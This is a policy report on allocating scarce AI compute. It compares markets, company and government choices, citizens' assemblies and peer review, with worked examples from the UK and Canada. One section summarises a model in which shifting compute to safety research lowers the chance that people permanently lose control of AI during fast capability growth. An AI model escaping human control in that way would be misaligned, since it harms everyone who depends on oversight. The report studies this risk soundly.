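# Deliberative mechanisms for deciding which problems powerful AI should work on

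## What is being shared out, and who decides now?

Training and running advanced AI models takes compute, which is processing capacity supplied mostly by specialised chips. Demand for compute exceeds supply, so somebody has to choose whether to use a given stock of chips for cancer research, testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, customers' spreadsheets, weapons or pure mathematics. Companies and governments now make nearly all such choices. Collective mechanisms would give some of these decisions to a wider group, such as a panel of specialists, citizens drawn by lot, or everyone who chooses to vote or donate. Most experience with such mechanisms comes from city budgets, research grants and public supercomputers, and AI compute differs from a city budget in ways that matter later in this report.

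### What compute is

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train one, a company runs huge amounts of text and other data through its chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished numbers to produce an answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes chip time. A short reply takes very little, but an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own with tools such as a web browser, can use millions of tokens.

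Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A capable model could in principle work on every open problem at once, but it can't in practice, largely because chip time is limited. Deciding what AI should work on therefore means, in practice, deciding how to allocate chip time.

The supply of computing power is growing fast, but demand seems to be growing faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that nearly $700 billion of capital spending by the big cloud companies in one year would still not meet full demand. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but people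 have responded by using more of it, and total spending has kept rising.

The shortage leads to rationing. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) describes heavy users who hit their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around the reset times, while companies added subscription tiers from free to more than $200 a month. The shortage also affects AI companies' finances. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took on $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's slide from profit to loss to that expense.

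The unit used here is the GPU-year, the work that one AI chip (a GPU) does in a year. A pool of 1,000 GPU-years, which is 1,000 chips running for twelve months, would cost about $26 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Treating the pool as a $26 million budget is harmless for some purposes, but it fails in three ways.

A city council can leave money in the bank while it deliberates, but unused chip-hours cannot be saved for later. If the people in charge of the pool take three months to agree and the chips stand idle meanwhile, they lose 250 of their 1,000 GPU-years. Some idleness is unavoidable even when decisions are quick: Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for public reporting of how AI companies use their chips, count spare machines, downtime and new racks that nobody has switched on yet.

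Chips also differ in computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts their combined power at 2 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, so each TPU was about as powerful as two and a half H100s. Anyone dividing a mixed stock of chips first has to convert them to a common unit. The conversion rate can favour one claimant over another, because a chip that is fast at training models may not be as fast at running them.

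Running 1,000 chips for a year provides as much computing time as running 12,000 for a month, but a large training run needs its chips at the same time and usually in one place, on a fast network, because they exchange results constantly. A hundred groups with 10 GPU-years each cannot separately train a model that one group with 1,000 GPU-years could. Running copies of an existing model is much easier to divide among groups. An equal division of the pool may therefore suit a hundred small studies but rule out the one big project that most participants wanted.

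### Uses, goals and projects

Arguments about what AI should work on often mix up three kinds of choice. The broadest is how to divide a company's compute between uses, such as serving customers, making the next model more capable, and safety research. The next is between goals, which are broad purposes such as cancer research or AI safety. The narrowest is between projects, which are specific proposals that each need a stated amount of compute. A person can have firm and reasonable views on whether to prioritize cancer research or crop disease without knowing which of two protein-folding proposals is better.

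There is very little public data on how AI companies divide their compute between uses. Dean and Larsen illustrate the division with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that detect misuse, 4% for other research and 2% for customer traffic that feeds back into training, with 7% idle. Real companies may divide theirs differently.

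In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI carries out, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute during July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would presumably be lower.

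The 6% figure covers only one week at one company, which did the measuring itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) relays several of the company's caveats. The count excludes work that improves safety and capability together, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, and safety research tends to need less compute than training a frontier model. A team of fifty people reading a model's reasoning might use fewer chips than one person running a training experiment. Press reports also disagree about what a companion figure of 12% measures. IT之家 gives it as the safety share within research that AI carries out, while EconoTimes gives it as the share of research compute used by such AI-driven work.

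How mixed work is classified matters most to anyone who wants to set these shares by rule. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, whatever else it does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way, because wrongly restricting a safety project does less harm than letting a capabilities project slip through. They note that the simplest robust definition would class everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they reject it partly because it would leave companies no protected compute for safety. Under any of these definitions, somebody decides where to draw the line between uses, so a company's safety share can rise or fall even if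 its chips keep doing the same work.

### Who chooses today

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that build the best-known models rent much of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used 10% to 15% of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Cloud companies and their customers use the rest for other work.

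That share is likely to rise, because the leading developers are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI had committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Rijo reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $895.4 billion of compute commitments. At the rent assumed above, the pool of 1,000 GPU-years costs about what Anthropic now spends on compute in six hours.

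Managers at these companies divide the chips between uses, under pressure from paying customers and investors. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts the company's total expenses that year at around $9.7 billion, based on press reports of its projections. Paying customers choose most of the goals pursued on the chips that serve them. Occasionally a company picks a goal itself, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it started a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases.

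The clearest recent case of a company choosing a problem is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which was whether solutions to these equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can, in a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force.

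OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company came to work on Navier–Stokes. It had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones, plus a few other important problems and some easier related ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a version of one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity). The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to build on. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after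 the first agents started. Producing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

Within five days, one company had made choices at every level. It put research compute into demonstrating what its model could do, chose mathematics for the demonstration, and moved the agents to the mathematical problem that looked most likely to be solved. By its own account, it did so because of a rumour, a sudden jump in the model's performance and early signs of success. It did not mention how much anyone outside the company needed the answer, except in the general sense that these are famous problems.

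The cost was modest by industry standards. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives spoke of "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. Many research funders could afford that for a famous problem, but they could not have bought the same effort because the model the agents used was not for sale.

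Arguments over credit and control began at once. The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had a result on the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI recognises their priority on it. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Axios said the episode raised the question of whether scientists can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries. If they cannot, the company that owns the tools gains influence over which problems outsiders dare to work on, as well as deciding how its own chips are used.

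The other complaint, which Hammersley (2026) had made a month earlier in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, is that only a few researchers, often employees of the AI companies, can use the best models with the tools and compute to get the most out of them. Hammersley grants that private laboratories have done great science before, Bell Labs above all. The essay's evidence is a handful of striking cases, but OpenAI's effort fits its argument well, since no university could have rented that model in September at any price. Bowne-Anderson (2026), in *Beyond Navier–Stokes*, used the same events to ask who controls scientific discovery and what AI's mathematical breakthroughs mean for corporate power. All this establishes that OpenAI alone chose the problem, but not that a different chooser would have picked a better one.

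Governments choose goals too, and more openly. On November 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order required the US Department of Energy to build a shared platform from the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, and gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges of national importance. The list had to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. In February 2026, the department announced 26 challenges, including fusion energy and the power grid. The goals are public and officials have to review them every year, but officials also draw up the list. For a citizen who would put crop disease ahead of fusion, the most direct way to say so is through an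 election.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which restricted a strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, to uses the company chose. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair the flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which paid for much of the compute. Plenty of security people thought this was the right decision, but Anthropic picked both the goal (defensive security) and the organisations that would pursue it.

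### What a collective method could govern

A collective method needs a compute pool, because it will not control all the world's chips. A compute pool is a fixed amount of compute that someone has set aside to share out by a stated procedure. It could come from three places.

Public computers are the obvious place to start, because their owners already answer to the public and the centres that run them already have procedures for dividing time, mostly expert review. But they are only a small part of the total. If five cloud companies hold 71% of AI compute, every other company and every government shares the remaining 29%. There is interest in enlarging the public share, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends a strategy for public-interest access to compute. In a foreword to the report, the university's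 rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, points out that an openly licensed model can stay out of reach for most people because the computing infrastructure it needs is concentrated elsewhere.

Companies can also donate compute, as Anthropic did with the Glasswing credits. A donor could let a group divide its gift through an assembly or a vote, without any change in law. But the donor decides how much to give and when to stop. Credits also usually work only on the donor's own models, under the donor's terms of use. These restrictions could prevent a group from using its share to train a rival model or probe the donor's systems for faults, even if it had voted to do so.

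The remaining source is a share of compute that the law requires companies to set aside. It is the only one of the three that could reach most of a company's compute against the company's wishes. One per cent of Anthropic's present spending would be about $400 million a year, or some fifteen pools of 1,000 GPU-years. The nearest existing proposals have a different purpose. Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* discusses a 15% cap on capabilities research, with the freed chips going to customers and safety research. It estimates that such a cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share open to AI research agents. Under all of these proposals, the company would still choose the goals and the projects. Giving outsiders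 a share of the compute would go further and would depend on someone being able to check the company's figures.

Four methods for dividing a pool have enough of a record to be worth comparing:

- In peer review, specialists in the same field score proposals, and a funder uses the scores to decide what to support.
- In a citizens' assembly, a lottery picks a group of residents, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions.
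- In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget.
- Quadratic funding is a rule that tops up private donations from a shared fund and favours projects with many donors over projects with a few large ones.

Suppose 100 people have to share out the pool of 1,000 GPU-years, and 60 of them favour medical research, 25 AI safety testing and 15 crop-disease research. If they vote for a single goal, medicine gets all 1,000 GPU-years and the goals favoured by the other 40 get nothing. Dividing the pool by headcount gives the three goals 600, 250 and 150. This seems fairer, but the crop-disease share is too small if the only promising project needs 200 GPU-years to work at all. Some of the 60 might prefer to give up 50 GPU-years of medical research to make that project possible, if someone asked them and someone competent had told them the project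 was good.

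## Why not leave the choice to prices, companies or governments?

Anyone who wants an assembly or a public vote to allocate compute has to explain what is wrong with leaving the choice to paying customers and AI companies, and why an elected government could not fix the problem on its own.

### The case for prices and company discretion

The classic argument for prices, made by the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1945, is that the facts people need to use resources well are scattered among millions of them, and prices let them act on those facts without reporting them to anybody. Suppose a hospital with a backlog of scans, a chemist with a promising molecule and a games studio that wants better dialogue all rent AI chips. When chips run short, the rent rises and whoever is least willing to pay for another hour gives it up, so nobody has to compare scans with dialogue. A committee would have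 to ask all three what the hour was worth, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. Prices discourage this because anyone who acts on an exaggerated value has to pay for the hour.

Companies can also move fast. OpenAI shifted thousands of agents to the Navier–Stokes problem within days, which few public bodies could do. And they bear the losses from their own choices, such as $10 million of compute wasted on a project, while a committee member who backs the same project loses nothing.

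Most AI chips exist because investors expected to control them and keep the proceeds. If a government takes a share, companies may buy fewer in future. Many people would also call it unfair, since having a good use for someone else's chips does not entitle a person to them. Both objections apply to compute that the law forces companies to set aside, but they have little force against sharing out time on a public supercomputer or donated compute.

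Finally, governments may choose badly. Ministers have reasons to favour projects that look good before the next election, and organised industries lobby. Some of the best evidence for this concern comes from people who want more public control. One Project, a group that builds tools for participatory decisions, recounts in its manifesto *How to Make AI Serve the Public* how the US Congress declared the airwaves public property and gave broadcasters duties to the public, and how industry lobbying gutted every meaningful duty over the following decades. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, warns that state-backed national AI programmes tend to fall under the influence of favoured suppliers, though the essay gives no cases.

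### What prices leave out

Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Imagine a company choosing between a hair-loss drug for 10,000 people who would each pay $1,000 and a malaria drug for a million people who could each pay $5. The first market is worth $10 million and the second $5 million, so the company uses its compute on hair loss. Economists often reply that governments should give poor people money and leave prices alone. That is a fair answer where a government will do it, but whoever runs a compute pool cannot redistribute the world's income before allocating the compute.

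Prices also fail for public goods, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily be kept from using. Suppose 100 people each value a research result at $30, and the work costs $2,000. Together they would pay up to $3,000, so the work is worth doing, but no one will spend $2,000 to get a $30 benefit. If they ask for voluntary contributions, 67 people giving $30 each would cover the cost, but each person does best to keep their money and hope the others pay.

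A patent can solve the problem for some research, because the owner can charge each user $20 and turn away those who won't pay. This works tolerably for a drug but badly for a method of detecting deception in AI systems, which protects people whether or not they have paid and does the most good if every company adopts it. Markets therefore tend to undersupply such safety research even when everyone is well informed and acts quickly.

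### The case for ministers and programme directors

A government can tax each of the 100 people $20, commission the work and leave each of them $10 better off. Voters can remove it if they dislike its choices. It can also concentrate compute on a few large projects, while a committee trying to please all its members might give every applicant a small share.

The United Kingdom is trying this approach with its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025, admits that public compute allocation had often been slow and fragmented, and had aimed more at keeping machines busy than at getting results. It promises to decide faster, back national priorities and prefer "big bets over small wins". AIRR would be open to all, but the government would not spread its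 capacity thinly.

The roadmap divides access into three tracks. A general track takes short projects from universities, companies and public bodies. A second track runs calls on themes the government has chosen, such as medical research, materials, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. UKRI, the national research funder, has opened the first of these calls. The third reserves capacity for two government bodies, the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Sovereign AI, which invests in British companies. Each body allocates its own portion. Because ministers chose to reserve this capacity, safety research does not have to compete with medical research for compute.

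The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report published by the science ministry, went further and recommended appointing "mission focussed AIRR programme directors" to allocate public compute, as the law firm Wiggin noted. A programme director is a specialist with a goal and a budget who chooses projects personally. This lets a good director back an unusual idea that would split a committee, or stop a failing project early, but a bad director can waste a year's compute before anyone notices.

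According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, the fund gives AIRR time to a small number of "strategically significant" firms, judged on their relevance to UK capability, growth prospects, technical quality and ambition, and need for compute. It advertises up to a million GPU-hours, which is about 114 GPU-years and would cost some $3 million at the rent assumed earlier. These criteria are sensible for building a national industry, but none of them measures how many people want the result.

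AIRR's early record is good. It is evidence that a state can set up supercomputers quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether officials choose well when capacity is scarce. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that consultants hired by the government called the speed and efficiency of AIRR's set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. But these users were rating something they had received free. More importantly, AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period the consultants studied, so its managers rarely had to turn down one good use for another.

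That test is now beginning. The consultants saw signs that demand was already reaching the limits of capacity, partly because of Sovereign AI's allocations. Salmon describes a separate forecast in which British demand for AI compute grows roughly thirtyfold by 2031, while the government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The UK government's progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) calls AIRR "free public compute". Because applicants pay nothing, they have little reason to limit their requests, so the selection rules alone must determine who gets compute. The industry body techUK welcomed the new allocation model but wanted more detail.

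Ministers can also change course or quarrel. Salmon notes that the current Labour government and its predecessor argued at length about whether anyone had allocated money for a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh. Saran (2026) reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* that the AI minister announced funding in June 2026 for computer access for open-source developers. This may well be a good use of the money, but voters who disagree will have to weigh it against taxes, hospitals and other issues at the next election.

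### Arguments for a wider say

In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) gives the most general argument for collective choice. He holds that the people who control an AI system's inputs (data, compute, expertise and energy) choose the measurable objective it pursues. He argues that most disputes about AI are therefore conflicts between groups who want different things, and that the people affected by AI decisions should have a say in the objectives.

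Kasy does not think individual property rights can protect people affected by AI. Suppose a health insurer asks people for medical data and guarantees that nobody can trace it back to them. Each person has little reason to refuse. The insurer then learns to predict a disease from public information and refuses to insure anyone likely to get it, including people who never shared their data. Similarly, a sale of computing time may suit both buyer and seller but harm others.

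Kasy suggests choosing decision-makers by lottery, or letting everyone vote on an issue or delegate their vote to someone they trust. Neither proposal settles who counts as affected. That might be patients for a drug trial, but it is nearly everyone for research that could change the whole economy. A vote on compute could also achieve only so much, given Kasy's own account of the inputs AI needs. In many fields data is scarcer than chips, so more GPU-years may do little for cancer research if the patient records it needs do not exist.

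One Project argues more bluntly that "AI serves whoever's paying." It wants the public to set goals for AI and governments to pursue them in two ways. Public bodies could commission AI for particular problems, which would create paying customers for work that the market neglects. Governments could also require companies that train on humanity's collective knowledge to devote a significant share of their resources to public priorities. One Project describes how similar duties on broadcasters failed, which is why it also wants the public to own governing stakes in large AI companies.

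One Project replies to the objection that this would be slow by saying that a citizens' assembly can produce policy in weeks, and that common rules make planning easier for companies. On national security, it proposes that the assembly set the framework and a technical body handle operations, much as a legislature does not approve individual military missions. It also cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules. The poll is decent evidence that people like the idea, but people who support such panels might not accept a panel's decision to cut their own field's compute.

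Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), of the research group Forethought, are more concerned with timing. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, they accept that markets will produce most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, but argue that "the market has gaps" and that work with little commercial appeal could arrive months or even years sooner if someone pushed it. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether a protection exists before the danger it addresses. For instance, a system that screens orders for dangerous DNA is far more useful if it is running before AI can help people design viruses. As AI takes over more research, changing priorities becomes nearly as easy as moving compute, so early decisions about compute matter more.

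Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note its author describes as work in progress, applies similar reasoning to governments. Its proposal is to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and to speed up helpful ones such as forecasting and policy analysis. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy AI that meets a stated standard. Under such a promise, the government chooses the goal and companies use their own knowledge to choose the projects. The note acknowledges that outsiders might modify a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities.

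Neither Forethought piece asks for assemblies or votes. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for steering compute deliberately, which a wise minister could do, and they would be content to persuade company leaders, governments or other influential people. The case for involving the public has to rest on the argument from Kasy and One Project that people disagree about goals and a small group will tend to favour its own. Even then, Lovén cautions that a public compute pool only moves the gatekeeping from capital markets to the design of the allocation rules, which leaves some of the power with whoever writes those rules, even if the public votes.

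### Who should give up compute for safety?

People who agree that safety research needs more compute can still disagree about where it should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take compute from either customers or capability research, the work that makes AI more powerful. The results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of any company.

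The model has one AI company, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Without intervention, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top experts. People may permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan sets the probability of this at 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%.

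At any moment, the monthly risk is

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of spending another month at the current level of capability, v is the speed at which capability is rising, k is the danger of each further step, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute in the model, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

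The regulator wants the lowest possible risk within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no milestone may slip by more than a year, in case a rival overtakes. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, their share falls from 45% to 35%, safety's share rises to nearly 15%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, the plan that uses more compute early lowers it to 14%.

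Taking compute from capability research cuts about 25% more hazard per unit, since slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also delays the finished system, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will eventually release. Which source is cheaper depends on how much compute customers can use once the work is finished:

| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Hazard cut per unit of service lost, if customers pay | The same, if capability research pays | Cheaper source |
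|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The break-even point is 63.5%, but it varies a lot. Capability research becomes the better source of compute in both cases if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of services, or if research uses more than 64% of compute at the start. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers, and concludes that, on those accounts, the compute should come from research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could still be below 64%.

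Gan lists further limits of the model: the hazard formulas are assumptions, there are no prices, rivals appear only as a deadline, and the company's compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. Gan also finds that the regulator loses little by committing to a fixed rule without knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also makes models more capable. The difficulty of classifying work that advances both safety and capabilities therefore matters in the model too.

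The result that bears most on who should choose concerns how to value customers' services. In the main version of the model, quadrupling the compute behind a service doubles its value. If value rises more slowly than that, research should give up compute even where customers could use all the compute it releases. If value rises faster, customers should give up compute even where they could use none of what research releases. Gan calls how fast value rises a choice about valuation, not an estimate. The regulator also has to decide how much service people should lose for a given cut in risk. A model can show what follows from each choice, but somebody still has to make these choices, and expertise in AI does not settle them.

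### Six tests and an example

Collective methods have faults of their own, so they need to face the same tests as prices and ministers:

- **Quality of choices:** whether the chosen projects achieve more than the rejected ones would have.
- **Proportionality:** whether a group making up a given share of the voters can direct about that share of the budget.
- **Resistance to manipulation:** how much anyone can gain by lying about their preferences, buying support or posing as many people. The extreme case is capture, when an interest controls the process that was meant to constrain it.
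- **Legitimacy:** whether people who lose still accept that the right people decided in a fair way.
- **Cost:** the money and time that organisers, applicants and participants spend on deciding.
- **Speed:** how long the decision takes, since the chips may stand idle meanwhile.

To illustrate these tests, suppose the 100 people in the example pool can now choose among five projects. Each person approves every project that serves their preferred goal and no others.

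| Project | Cost in GPU-years | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 400 | The 60 who favour medical research |
| Dementia | 300 | The same 60 |
| Antibiotics | 300 | The same 60 |
| Safety testing | 250 | The 25 who favour AI safety |
| Crop disease | 150 | The 15 who favour crop research |

The five projects need a total of 1,400 GPU-years, but the pool has only 1,000, so they cannot all run. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each project can run only if it gets its full amount and that all the chips are alike.

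If the projects with the most approvals win, the three medical projects use up the whole pool and 40 people get nothing. A minister who sided with the majority would do the same. In a proportional division, the 60 could direct 600 GPU-years, enough for dementia and antibiotics, and the remaining 400 would cover safety testing and crop disease. Everyone would get something they approve of, but the cancer project would get nothing. If it was by far the most promising of the five, the division would have sacrificed quality for proportionality, and nobody could tell that from the approvals alone.

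## Can expert reviewers pick the best uses?

The approvals in the example pool could not show whether the cancer project was far more promising than the other four. The usual way to find out is peer review, which research funders and many public supercomputer centres already rely on.

### A compute competition, step by step

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates the country's public research supercomputers, received 702 applications for its 2025 Resource Allocation Competition, nearly twice as many as in 2016. Winners pay nothing. The Alliance measures GPU time in reference units, counting an Nvidia A100 as 4 units and an H100 as 12.2. Applicants requested 43,862 unit-years and the Alliance awarded 13,673, or 31%. The GPU awards for the whole country equal about 1,120 H100s running for a year, only slightly more than the example pool of 1,000 GPU-years.

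An applicant writes up to ten pages on the project's aims, methods, team and computing needs. Staff then do a technical review, checking that the software will run on the requested machine, that it can use many processors efficiently, and that the amount requested is reasonable. More than 100 volunteers from Canadian universities do the scientific review, in ten committees that cover fields from subatomic physics to the humanities. Each application receives a single score out of 5.

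For the 2026 round, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* gives research methods 70% of the score and the team's expertise and management 30%. Reviewers must declare a conflict of interest if the applicant works in their department, was their student or supervisor in the past five years, or has published with them in the past two. Applications that score 2.0 or lower get nothing, which is a low cutoff given that the average score in 2025 was 3.9.

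The Alliance also changed its first criterion for reviewers, from the project's scientific excellence in 2025 to its feasibility in 2026. Reviewers were to judge feasibility on what the researchers would do and deliver "and not on why it is important". Likely advances in the field still count, but a careful plan for a minor study can now more easily beat a rough plan for a major one.

A formula then turns scores into awards. *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022), a set of slides on the method, describes its use for ordinary processors (CPUs) in the 2021 round, when researchers requested about twice what the machines could supply. The Alliance first scaled each request by the rank of its score, so a project that scored higher than 85% of the others kept roughly 85% of its request. It then cut large requests more than small ones, much as an income tax takes more from higher earnings. The first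 100 core-years (one processor core running for a year) were exempt from this second cut, the next 900 were reduced by 24%, and anything above 1,000 was reduced by 38%. Small requests with low scores got some protection.

| Score | Core-years requested | Core-years awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4,320 | 2,792 | 65% |
| 4.8 | 230 | 199 | 87% |
| 4.0 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 48% |
| 4.0 | 225 | 158 | 70% |
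| 3.1 | 1,050 | 187 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 53 | 53 | 100% |

The project that asked for 230 core-years, for instance, received 199, which was the first 100 plus 76% of the other 130. The Alliance could hardly have avoided cutting the large requests, because a sixth of the applicants had asked for 72% of the core-years.

Almost everyone gets something under this formula, which probably helps people accept the result. But the formula suits work that researchers can do on a smaller scale. The safety project in the example pool needs all of its 250 GPU-years, so an award of 65% would use about 160 GPU-years and achieve nothing.

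The Alliance bases GPU awards on the score as well as the technical justification, the group's size and past GPU use, and the research area. Although it turned down 69% of the demand in 2025, it awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity. Any researcher with an account can run jobs on the rest. *What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?* (Desjardins, 2025) explains that an award is a target share of a machine rather than a reserved set of chips. When a winner has no work waiting, the system passes the share to other users. A compute pool could copy this arrangement to avoid leaving chips idle while people deliberate.

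Adding chips has eased the shortage less than one might expect. Canada's GPU capacity roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 allocation rounds, but requests rose by 83%, and the share of demand that the Digital Research Alliance of Canada met rose only from 21% to 31%. The Alliance's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* show that it had met between 15% and 39% of demand in every year since 2016.

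Applications for the 2026 round closed on November 4, 2025, and its awards began in April 2026. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) describes an award to a project on the welfare and environmental effects of dairy and poultry farming. The project received 558 core-years and 10 GPU unit-years, which the Alliance valued at about CA$184,000. Ten unit-years is equivalent to using two and a half A100s for a year. The Alliance accepts no GPU request below 25 unit-years, so the project got at most 40% of the GPU time it asked for.

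The deadline for the next round was November 3, 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. If that round keeps to the same timetable, a researcher who had an idea on November 5, 2025 will get an award for it in April 2027 at the earliest. That is a long wait in a field where the best models change every few months, and until then the researcher can use only spare capacity.

### Officials set the goals

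In the Canadian competition, each field's share of compute depends on how many people apply, how much they ask for, how their committee scores them, and how the Alliance weighs research areas. Nobody decides how much each field should get. If the chemistry committee scores more generously than the neuroscience committee, the formula will move compute to chemistry unless staff correct for it, even though nobody has argued that chemistry matters more.

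The choice of committees also affects who reviews a proposal. Research on detecting deception in AI models has no committee of its own. It would probably go to the computer sciences and mathematics committee, where a reviewer might be an expert on databases or number theory.

Canada also has three AI clusters, Vulcan, Killarney and TamIA, that are not part of the competition. The University of Alberta's *PAICE Allocations and compute scheduling* sets out how computing time on them is divided. Holders of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a prestigious research post, and their equivalents get 45%. Faculty affiliated with the national AI institutes get 40%, other faculty in AI programmes get 10%, and faculty who apply AI to other subjects get 5%. Projects within each group have equal shares. This system is quick, and it keeps leading AI researchers in Canada, which may be the aim. But a cancer specialist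 with an excellent idea for using AI has access only to the 5% share, unless they also hold a post that qualifies them for another group.

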